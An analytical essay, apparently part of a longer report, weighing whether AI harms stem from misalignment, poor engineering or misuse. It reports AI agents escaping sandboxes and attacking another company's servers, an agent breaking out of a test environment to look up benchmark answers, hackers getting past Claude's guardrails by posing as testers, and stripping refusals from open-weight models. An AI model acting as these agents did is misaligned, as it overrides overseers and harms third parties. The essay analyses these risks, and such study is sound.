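The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic puts around its public models. To register an account for its package, Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number. It also treated the date, 2026, as evidence that the situation was staged. Anthropic concedes that this behaviour fell short of what it wants, but considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because it found no model pursuing a goal of its own. The company was judging its own products, though it was also arranging a review by METR. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed the break-in.

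### Misaligned aims or poor engineering

LeCun blames the incidents on leaky sandboxes, meaning faults in the isolated test environments (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, made a similar argument in November 2026. In Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, he argues for controlling outcomes "regardless of what's running inside" a system, and for never giving an agent more permissions than the person operating it. If that works, a developer does not need to know a model's goals.

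Much evidence supports this reading. OpenAI had monitoring software but did not use it when testing its models' most dangerous skills. It estimates that its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it improved that monitor with hindsight. Anthropic told its models something false about where they were.

Flaws in the sandbox explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked another company, many after writing that the attack was out of scope. Neither OpenAI's researchers nor any user intended the attack, so it was misalignment as well as bad engineering. OpenAI attributes it partly to training. During a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they should not have probed and shared data without permission, and training reinforced the probing.

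Anthropic's incidents are more mixed. Shah and colleagues call a harm a mistake when the reason for it lies outside the system, as a false statement in the prompt does. That definition covers much of what the Claude models did, but not Opus 4.7 continuing after it had recognised a real company. Mythos 5 is somewhere in between, because it wrote down the correct concern and then reasoned its way to rejecting it.

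If poor engineering fully explains the incidents, they support the causal version of the omission argument, because someone can name a missing measure for each one. But the people who left those measures out worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of developers that the argument usually excuses. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The developers also had a good reason to leave some safeguards off, since a developer that never tests a model without them cannot know what they need to prevent.

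If misaligned aims contributed to these incidents, the argument that blame lies with whoever omits guardrails has a harder problem, because the models had guardrails. The Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol had all been through safety training. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. Counting unknown flaws as omitted guardrails would make every developer guilty of omission, because all complex software has them.

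The defender's better reply is that "proper guardrails" means the full set, running at once. OpenAI has some evidence for this from a test it built after the attack, in which its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of over 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That reduction might have been enough to prevent the attack, but it would not make the models safe in the way the omission argument requires. A hundredth of 700 agents is seven, and in July a single agent found both the working credentials and the first way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, after which hundreds of others joined in. Seven scattered agents might never have found each other, but as companies run more agents and the agents become more skilled, the failure rate has to keep falling to stop the danger from growing.

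### How far alignment training carries over

A developer can train a model on only a small share of the situations it will meet, so a trained guardrail has to work in situations the training left out. LeCun complains that when developers fine-tune language models for common questions, there are always many uncommon ones on which a model that seemed smart suddenly looks stupid. His complaint is about the quality of answers, but the same worry applies to safety.

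The July attack is evidence that training carries over, though not always in the way developers want. OpenAI had taught some agents to work together on a task using a tool built for the purpose. The company thinks this is why other agents, which had no such tool, found their own ways to communicate.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Documents about how Claude should behave and why also helped, as did stories of AIs behaving well. Training a model on cases that resembled the test improved its test score but not its behaviour in separate audits, so anyone who looked only at the test could have mistaken that model for a safe one.

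Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, which Anthropic published in December 2026, is less encouraging. Lindsey's team writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since the first comes from a few methods that worked on one test and the second from experience with many methods. In Anthropic's own incidents, the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, which looks more hopeful, but the models faced different scenarios and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

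OpenAI's response to the July attack looks partly like drilling, since it is building training tasks that reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, for staying within their permissions and for distrusting unauthorised instructions. If the result from Kutasov and colleagues holds for OpenAI's models, these tasks will help most in situations that resemble July's. OpenAI accepts that future incidents may look different, and it prioritises general techniques that would also work on kinds of misalignment nobody has foreseen.

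## How people can misuse a guarded model, and what alignment does to that risk

A model with no harmful aims of its own could still help someone kill a great many people. For a guarded model to cause a catastrophe this way, four things have to be true:

- somebody wants to cause mass harm
- the model gives them an ability they would otherwise lack
- they can get access to the model
- its guardrails fail or do not apply to them

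Few people meet even the first condition, and most who do lack the skill to kill on that scale. Biosecurity specialists worry that AI could give them that skill.

### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the harm people are expected to do with it minus the harm they would have done without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls the second quantity the baseline. A poisoner who would have found the same recipe in a library adds to the baseline, not to the model's marginal risk.

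In a hypothetical world, 1,000 people a year try to start a deadly epidemic, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The chance of an epidemic is then about 1% a year. If a model triples everyone's chances, the figure rises to about 3%, so the model adds about two percentage points of risk. If an epidemic killed a million people, the model would add about 20,000 expected deaths a year, even though each attacker would still almost certainly fail.

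AI companies set their own limits on how dangerous a model may become, and they word those limits differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing the limits for misuse on expected harm, with the baseline counted separately, so that outsiders can compare companies and eventually enforce a common limit. Expected harm is hard to estimate because, for example, nobody knows how many people would try to start an epidemic.

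Companies also use marginal risk to defend themselves. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times story in which biosecurity experts who test chatbots said they were given detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said a chatbot gave him steps he had not thought to ask about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

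This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a model can help a lot without revealing any secrets. It can find the relevant facts among thousands of papers, put them in order and explain why an experiment failed. The defence is also getting harder to make. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) acknowledged that Claude Fable 5, a model available to the public, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". Researchers use "uplift" to mean the ability that AI adds, and Anthropic said it meant capabilities such a person could not find anywhere else.

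### What people have done with Claude

Much of the detailed public evidence about misuse comes from Anthropic, which publishes accounts of people it has caught. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group attacked about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The hackers got past its guardrails by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm testing defences.

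The hackers' claim to be security testers worked because real testers make the same requests. Claude's safety training made it refuse to help with attacks, but it had little evidence beyond the hackers' word about whether this was one.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used AI agents to monitor whether security software detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until it evaded detection. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and stole over 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Criminals without state backing used similar methods. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into one software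 provider and stole the data of roughly 200 of its customers.

Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they organise AI agents to do the work, rather than for their technical skill.

Some users were building weapons, which is closer to mass killing than stealing data is. A cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team, with one writing guidance software for rockets and missiles and another reviewing it. The cell hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that its purpose wasn't clear from any single one. Anthropic's guardrails blocked many of the requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

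These are the most striking cases Anthropic found, and it says they are not typical. They exclude anyone it failed to notice. They also cannot be used to measure marginal risk, because nobody knows how far the same people would have got without Claude.

### The biological cases

Anthropic describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons, and Claude's guardrails worked in two of them. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity. The project was planned for a military research institute. In another case, a researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on stronger models confined the researcher to some of Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judges that those models gave limited, mostly clerical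 help.

The classifiers let the other three through. In one, Opus 5 took about an hour to write an entire grant application for research on how relatives of the smallpox virus disable the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The remaining two involved venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so this work went ahead mostly unhindered.

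Anthropic banned the accounts but does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm. The cases show that people can get sensitive help from a guarded model, but not whether anyone involved wanted a weapon. The scientists themselves may not have known whether their work was for one. Anthropic mentions Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive. A guardrail based on the user's intentions would not have stopped the researchers who believed this.

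The omission argument depends on guardrails that stop people who want to do harm. This is a serious problem in biology, where a request from a weapons programme can be identical to one from a vaccine laboratory. Anthropic first released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions by passing them to the less capable Opus 5. In August 2026 it loosened the classifier, and the number of biology questions passed on fell by about 85% in its tests. The original version got in the way of people who wanted to understand their own blood tests, and even the looser one blocks so much virology and toxicology that professional biologists cannot use Fable 5 for their research. These obstacles to legitimate use count against the argument that the original version was the proper guardrail and that Anthropic left it out.

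Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer its models' strongest biological abilities is to vet the people and institutions who use them. Vetting should work well against strangers with a grudge, but much less well against a respected scientist at a respected institute whose government runs a secret weapons programme.

### Whether AI helps novices in practice

Controlled trials come closer to measuring marginal risk, because they compare people who have AI with similar people who do not. The largest public one in a biology laboratory is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet alone. The models ran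 without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Only four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through nearly every stage, even when they did not finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

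With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If AI changed the chance of a successful attack by the same proportion in the hypothetical world above, the effect would range from about 2,600 fewer deaths a year to about 16,000 more. These figures are not forecasts, because a task in a supervised laboratory is not an attack. But they show why a trial can find no significant difference without ruling out a large risk.

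*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found a more mundane cause for the result than a lack of tacit knowledge (skill that comes only from practice), which many people had blamed. One task required choosing the right pieces of DNA before joining them together. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, of whom 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method on their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%.

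The models in the trial often gave bad advice, and according to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This makes the trial weaker evidence about current AI. Better models would not help much if a lack of practical skill were the only obstacle, but if wrong answers were a large part of it, the obstacle shrinks with each new model.

Computer-based tests have raised much more concern about biosecurity than laboratory tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although it made no clear difference on a test of long written answers about virology. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on 322 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored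 55 to 61% by themselves. The novices therefore fell well short of what the models could do, and people with more training might well get more out of them.

The UK's AI Security Institute has also tested whether written plans would work in a real laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus than those using the internet. This result covers only the planning stage.

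The contrast with Anthropic's cases is sharper in hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 157 participants, half of them with access to AI, attempted three complete attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technically trained people who finished by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Half the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times, so the guardrails slowed them down.

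The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and for part of that time real attackers were using Claude to rob and spy on dozens of organisations. The two findings are compatible because volunteers in a trial have fixed tasks and limited time, whereas the attackers built systems of agents that could work on many targets at once. Anthropic also published only cases in which something notable happened.

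The trials mostly test whether AI can make a beginner dangerous, and they provide little evidence about how much it helps people who are already dangerous. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that agents let experts test far more biological designs than before. There are far fewer experts than beginners, and probably very few experts want a catastrophe. Those who do may work for states, which can pay for laboratories and staff.

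### People whom the guardrails do not bind

Refusals, classifiers and customer checks guard against misuse by a model's users, but not by its developer. The leaders of an AI company can have a version of the model trained without refusals or run it without classifiers, as OpenAI did for legitimate reasons in its July 2026 tests. A government may be able to force them to do so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call misuse by a system's designers the most straightforward scenario, because the designers' job is to change how AI systems behave.

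States can therefore misuse a model either as outsiders or by controlling its developer. The Russian spies and the Chinese hackers were outsiders who had to deceive Anthropic to use its model, and Anthropic could cut off their access. A state that controls a developer does not face those obstacles. Some actors are already preparing to do without a foreign company. One China-based researcher in Anthropic's cases used Claude to build software that ranked air-defence targets, including sites in Taiwan, while also running a model on an internal network that Anthropic could not see or shut down.

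The danger grows with the model's abilities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical future AI that surpasses people in virtually every mental ability, and take up a 2023 argument by the philosopher Simon Friederich. If a small group had a monopoly or near-monopoly on AGI that obeyed it, the group's power could be "far superior to that provided by any technology today". The group could take over a country in secret or persuade its population to accept them as rulers. A dictator now needs soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to shoot or to falsify vote counts. A sufficiently capable and obedient AI could replace many of them.

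Friederich's argument relies on the group being far ahead of everyone else. If several rivals had comparable systems, each could resist the others, so a single ruler would be less likely. But more people would then command a system that could do enormous damage, which makes reckless or murderous use more likely.

The argument that blame lies with whoever omits guardrails is true of misuse by insiders, but it doesn't help prevent it. The person who leaves the guardrails off is the same person who wants the harm, so urging developers to install guardrails does nothing about a developer who intends to be exempt from them.

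### Takeover by a system or by its owners

Friederich's scenario needs an AI that obeys, and making AI do what people intend is the purpose of alignment research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build their main argument on this. An aligned AGI does what its operators want, and they may want to seize power. Anyone who believes that a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity and seize power for itself should accept that people who command an equally capable system could do it too.

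An AI system that ignores its operators is of little use to them in committing a crime. Setting up a dictatorship takes thousands of steps over months or years, and a conspirator cannot rely on an AI that might drop the plan halfway through and pursue something else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that without any alignment, catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, and in many cases perhaps practically impossible. If they are right, better alignment would lower the risk that the system takes over but raise the risk that its owners use it to do so.

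They do not think this follows from the definition of alignment alone, so they look at particular techniques. Their assessment is tentative and mainly concerns future systems.

| Technique | What it does | Likely effect on catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | People or another AI rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely | Raises the risk by making the model more helpful and honest with everyone, including people with bad aims. Training it to avoid harmful answers works against this |
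| Representation engineering | Developers insert patterns into a model's internal activity, for instance to make it more honest | Raises the risk, because the same method can make a model less honest or more willing to do harm |
| Corrigibility | The system lets people correct it and change its goals | Raises the risk, because whoever can correct the system can also redirect it towards harm |
| Robustness | The model behaves the same way when it receives strange or hostile input | Could lower the risk by defeating jailbreaks, with no direct way of making misuse easier |
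| AI control | Developers limit and watch what a model can do, in case it is working against them | Could lower the risk, though it is hard to do without other drawbacks |

The danger a technique adds also depends on who can use it. Anyone with a chatbot account can try a jailbreak. Retraining a model through feedback requires a service that allows it, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which normally only the developer has. Anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open-weight model can use all three techniques.

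Constitutional AI is a form of learning from feedback in which an AI does the rating according to written principles. Its developers warned in 2022, in a passage quoted by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, that the technique makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". The same procedure works whatever the principles say.

Corrigibility is the clearest example of the conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. It allows people to stop and retrain a system that has picked up the wrong goal, but it gives that power to whoever is in charge, including someone who took control by force.

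Safety research probably adds less misuse risk than the argument implies. A fair estimate would use marginal risk here too, comparing the world with this research to the world without it. Companies would train their models to follow instructions even if nobody worried about takeover, because customers do not pay for a model that ignores them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves note this incentive. Most of the obedience a criminal needs would therefore exist anyway, and safety research adds misuse risk only through the extra control it provides.

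That extra control may matter most for the largest crimes. A hacker whose model goes wrong one time in ten can start again, but someone planning a coup can't, so the last improvements in reliability could help the coup planner much more than the hacker.

### Why the conflict is not inevitable

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a developer can in principle reduce the risk of either misuse or misalignment without raising the other. Alignment comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned well enough never to attempt a takeover, yet still refuse to help anyone else attempt one. Conversely, a partly aligned system might obey long enough to carry out one terrible order and still be likely to seize power later.

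They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares its operators' present goals and keeps them even if the operators change their minds, while a dynamically aligned system changes its goals to match theirs. Suppose a peaceful government builds a statically aligned system and a general then overthrows the government. The system goes on pursuing the old government's goals, which makes it hard for the general to use. A dynamically aligned system might start pursuing the general's goals if the general becomes the person it answers to. But if the makers of a statically aligned system learn that they gave it a bad goal, it may not adopt a better one, in which case it has become misaligned.

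Developers could also build a system that actively resists misuse. A system more capable than any human should be good at recognising and refusing attempts to exploit it, provided that it has this goal. It might still have a backdoor, and customers may not want such a system, since they are paying for an assistant that does what they ask.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have more hope for measures outside the model. They think slowing the race between developers should reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment, because hurried companies skimp on every kind of safety. They expect similar benefits from independent testing before release, clear liability for harm, and checks on who buys access. These measures do not make any AI easier to command, so they should not help a would-be dictator. Some could still fail, for example because a government that intends to misuse AI is unlikely to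 enforce rules against itself.

They expect social measures to do more against misuse than against a sudden takeover by a superhuman system. Misuse depends on what people want, what they can get and who is watching them, all of which institutions can influence. Laws will not restrain a system that has escaped human control and is both able and disposed to overpower everyone. A gradual takeover, in which people hand over one decision after another, would leave institutions more time to respond.

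Even if the conflict is unavoidable, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not recommend giving up on alignment. Alignment may remove more risk than it adds, but nobody has measured either amount well enough to know.

### Aligned to whom

The word "aligned" doesn't specify whose wishes a system follows, and who could misuse the system depends largely on that. Suppose a head of government tells an AI system to plan the arrest of every opposition member of parliament. A system aligned to its user would plan the arrests. It would also carry out any other user's harmful requests, which is why companies do not sell models that simply obey.

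A system aligned to its developer refuses to help a government act against its opposition if the company has told it to refuse. This protects the opposition for as long as the company resists government pressure. The company's leaders could still order the system to help, and officials could threaten or replace them. The number of people who might misuse the system falls from millions of users to a handful of insiders, but each insider has far more power than an ordinary user.

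A system aligned to a set of values, such as respect for elections and for human life, would refuse anyone who asked it to violate them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the most inclusive version, in which the system gives weight to every being whose interests count morally. By definition, no one could use such a system to trample on everyone else. But someone must choose the values, and training must instil them correctly. If either step goes wrong, a system that refuses to be misused, even by a tyrant, may also refuse to be corrected, which would make the mistake more dangerous.

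Real models combine all three kinds of alignment. They follow users within limits set by the company, and training also gives them some tendencies that hold no matter who is asking. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, refused harmful requests even from its own designers. But the designers could have retrained it to comply, since a small amount of further training can undo this kind of refusal. Alignment to values therefore protects people from a developer only as long as the developer leaves it in place.

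For this reason, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want safety tests to cover misuse by designers as well as by users. They also want companies to publish enough about their training for outsiders to judge whose interests the training favours. A company that planned to misuse its model could omit the incriminating details, so inspectors would also need access to the model and its training.

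## How a model built or altered by others causes harm

A developer can retrain its own model, ban a user from it or take it offline, but it can't do any of this to a model that runs on somebody else's computers. New abilities that first appear in one developer's model usually appear in other people's models within a year, and some of those models have weaker guardrails or none.

### How an ability spreads

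The simplest route is for another company to develop a capable model independently. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026 since AISI began testing for it. Both models are closed, meaning people can use them only through a service the developer controls. If two rivals can make such a jump in the same month, a company that cares much less about safety could make it too.

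A company can also learn from a rival's model through distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to many questions and training another model to answer the same way. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Three American security agencies later accused six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say it greatly reduces the time and money needed to train a leading model.

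China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). American companies also distill rivals' models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models.

Anthropic argues that models copied in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Collecting a model's answers does not copy its classifiers, which are separate software, and the copier can discard any refusals before training. Refusals may still slow the copying of dangerous skills, because the copier cannot train on attack code that the original model refused to write. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models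 by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was much worse than the best American models at attacking software.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from a Chinese technology news site, puts Moonshot's newest model at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The thief would no longer face the developer's classifiers and monitoring, and could remove the refusals trained into the weights. A developer's main guardrail against theft is therefore its security. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, which is a reason to doubt that such security is airtight.

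The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can adjust them to make the model stop refusing requests. This used to take expertise, but free software now automates it. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. The maker of one tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models and had downloaded them 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Most of those downloads were probably harmless, since people also want models that will write violent fiction or answer frank medical questions.

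Because the weights are public, the developer also permanently loses its other guardrails. AISI points out that the developer cannot monitor private copies, ban their users or withdraw the copies if somebody later discovers a danger.

Leaving dangerous material out of training is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Leaving the material out therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3%, so the public still received a much more capable hacking tool. Someone with the right data could also try to train the missing skills back in.

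### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag in days, from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. *Open-weight models* collects similar comparisons by the research group Epoch AI. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared one leading Chinese model with older American ones in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

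| Source and date | What it compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | About 3 months by 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
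| CAISI, April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7's and 4.8's, but on a secret test that CAISI wrote, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

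It isn't clear that the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. In hacking, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its newer figure shows open-weight models catching up. On general ability, however, Epoch AI's average lag grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. These figures also measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Developers often have stronger models in-house, so the time between a company first reaching an ability and everyone else getting it is longer.

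AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Open-weight models seem to have done so by November. CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in web-browser software into working attacks. A comparison published by IT之家 puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at 74.7%, though the testers may have run the benchmark differently. By then the leading models scored higher, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 91% and GPT-6 Astra at 100%.

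Running these models is also cheap for anyone who can rent the hardware. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What defenders can do with the time

A lag of several months gives defenders a head start. If a closed model can find serious flaws in widely used software, its developer can first give it to that software's maintainers, who can fix the flaws before an unguarded model finds them. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it kept out of general release and offered to selected organisations for defensive work. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai also warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

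Fixes help only after people install them. A hospital that updates its software every three months would have one or two chances to do so during a five-month lag. Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers. Epoch AI tested this with security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Such an attack needs only one click from the victim. Software makers therefore have to deliver fixes much sooner after publishing them.

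A few months would help much less against biological weapons. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer, and defenders may not know which disease to prepare for. AISI's estimate covers only hacking, and AISI cautions against applying the figure to other abilities.

### How much safeguards differ

Developers' safeguards can differ greatly. In 2025 NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, tried a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's most secure model. The model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test.

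Some Chinese models have improved since then. CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused when the testers had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building attacks, without saying that they meant harm. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

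CAISI treats these results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone who runs the model privately can remove its refusals. This makes the comparison with closed models somewhat misleading, because a determined attacker will get around an open-weight model's refusals even if the developer trains it to refuse as firmly as Claude does. Better refusals would still stop casual users and protect people who use the model through the developer's service.

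Developers can also change course quickly. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Alibaba released the latest version of its main Qwen model without its weights. Both decisions followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The division between careful American developers and careless Chinese ones was always too simple, and it is less accurate now than it was in 2025.

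### Why a missing guardrail does not mean misuse

A missing guardrail means only that nothing stops a malicious person, or the model itself, from causing harm. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is an example of both.

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), its safeguards did not stop it from building attacks or carrying them out against a simulated network. Moonshot released it without the additional safeguards used in the public versions of the leading American models. The testers had to switch those safeguards off to measure what the American models could do.

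Anyone could then use Kimi K3 for an attack, but it is less clear how much it would help them. The simulated attack had 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed 17 on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody told it to and gave it a way in, but the simulated network had no defenders. On ExploitBench, the model failed in all 41 tasks to reach the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target.

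In August, researchers reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment made by AISI. Constantin reports that it did so to look up a benchmark's answers online. Unlike some American models, it did not try to break into other companies, according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. Nobody at Moonshot or among the testers appears to have wanted the breakout. It resembles the reward hacking described earlier and is better evidence of misalignment than of misuse.

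Neither episode came close to a catastrophe. The release shows that a developer can publish a capable model without its rivals' safeguards, even with no ill intent. It does not show how likely a much stronger model would be to kill anyone, or how many people used Kimi K3 for attacks. There is better evidence of actual misuse for DeepSeek's model. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers used it against organisations in 14 countries.

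Removing guardrails can also make misalignment more dangerous, even when the person who removes them means no harm. During the July attack on Hugging Face, a few of OpenAI's agents refused to take part. Someone might strip the refusals from an open-weight model because it won't write a murder scene, and later use it as an agent to run an online shop. That agent may be less likely to object when another agent suggests breaking into a supplier's computers. Neither the original developer nor the person who altered the model would have wanted the resulting harm, so it belongs in the right-hand column of the grid even though somebody deliberately removed a guardrail.

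### The case for open release

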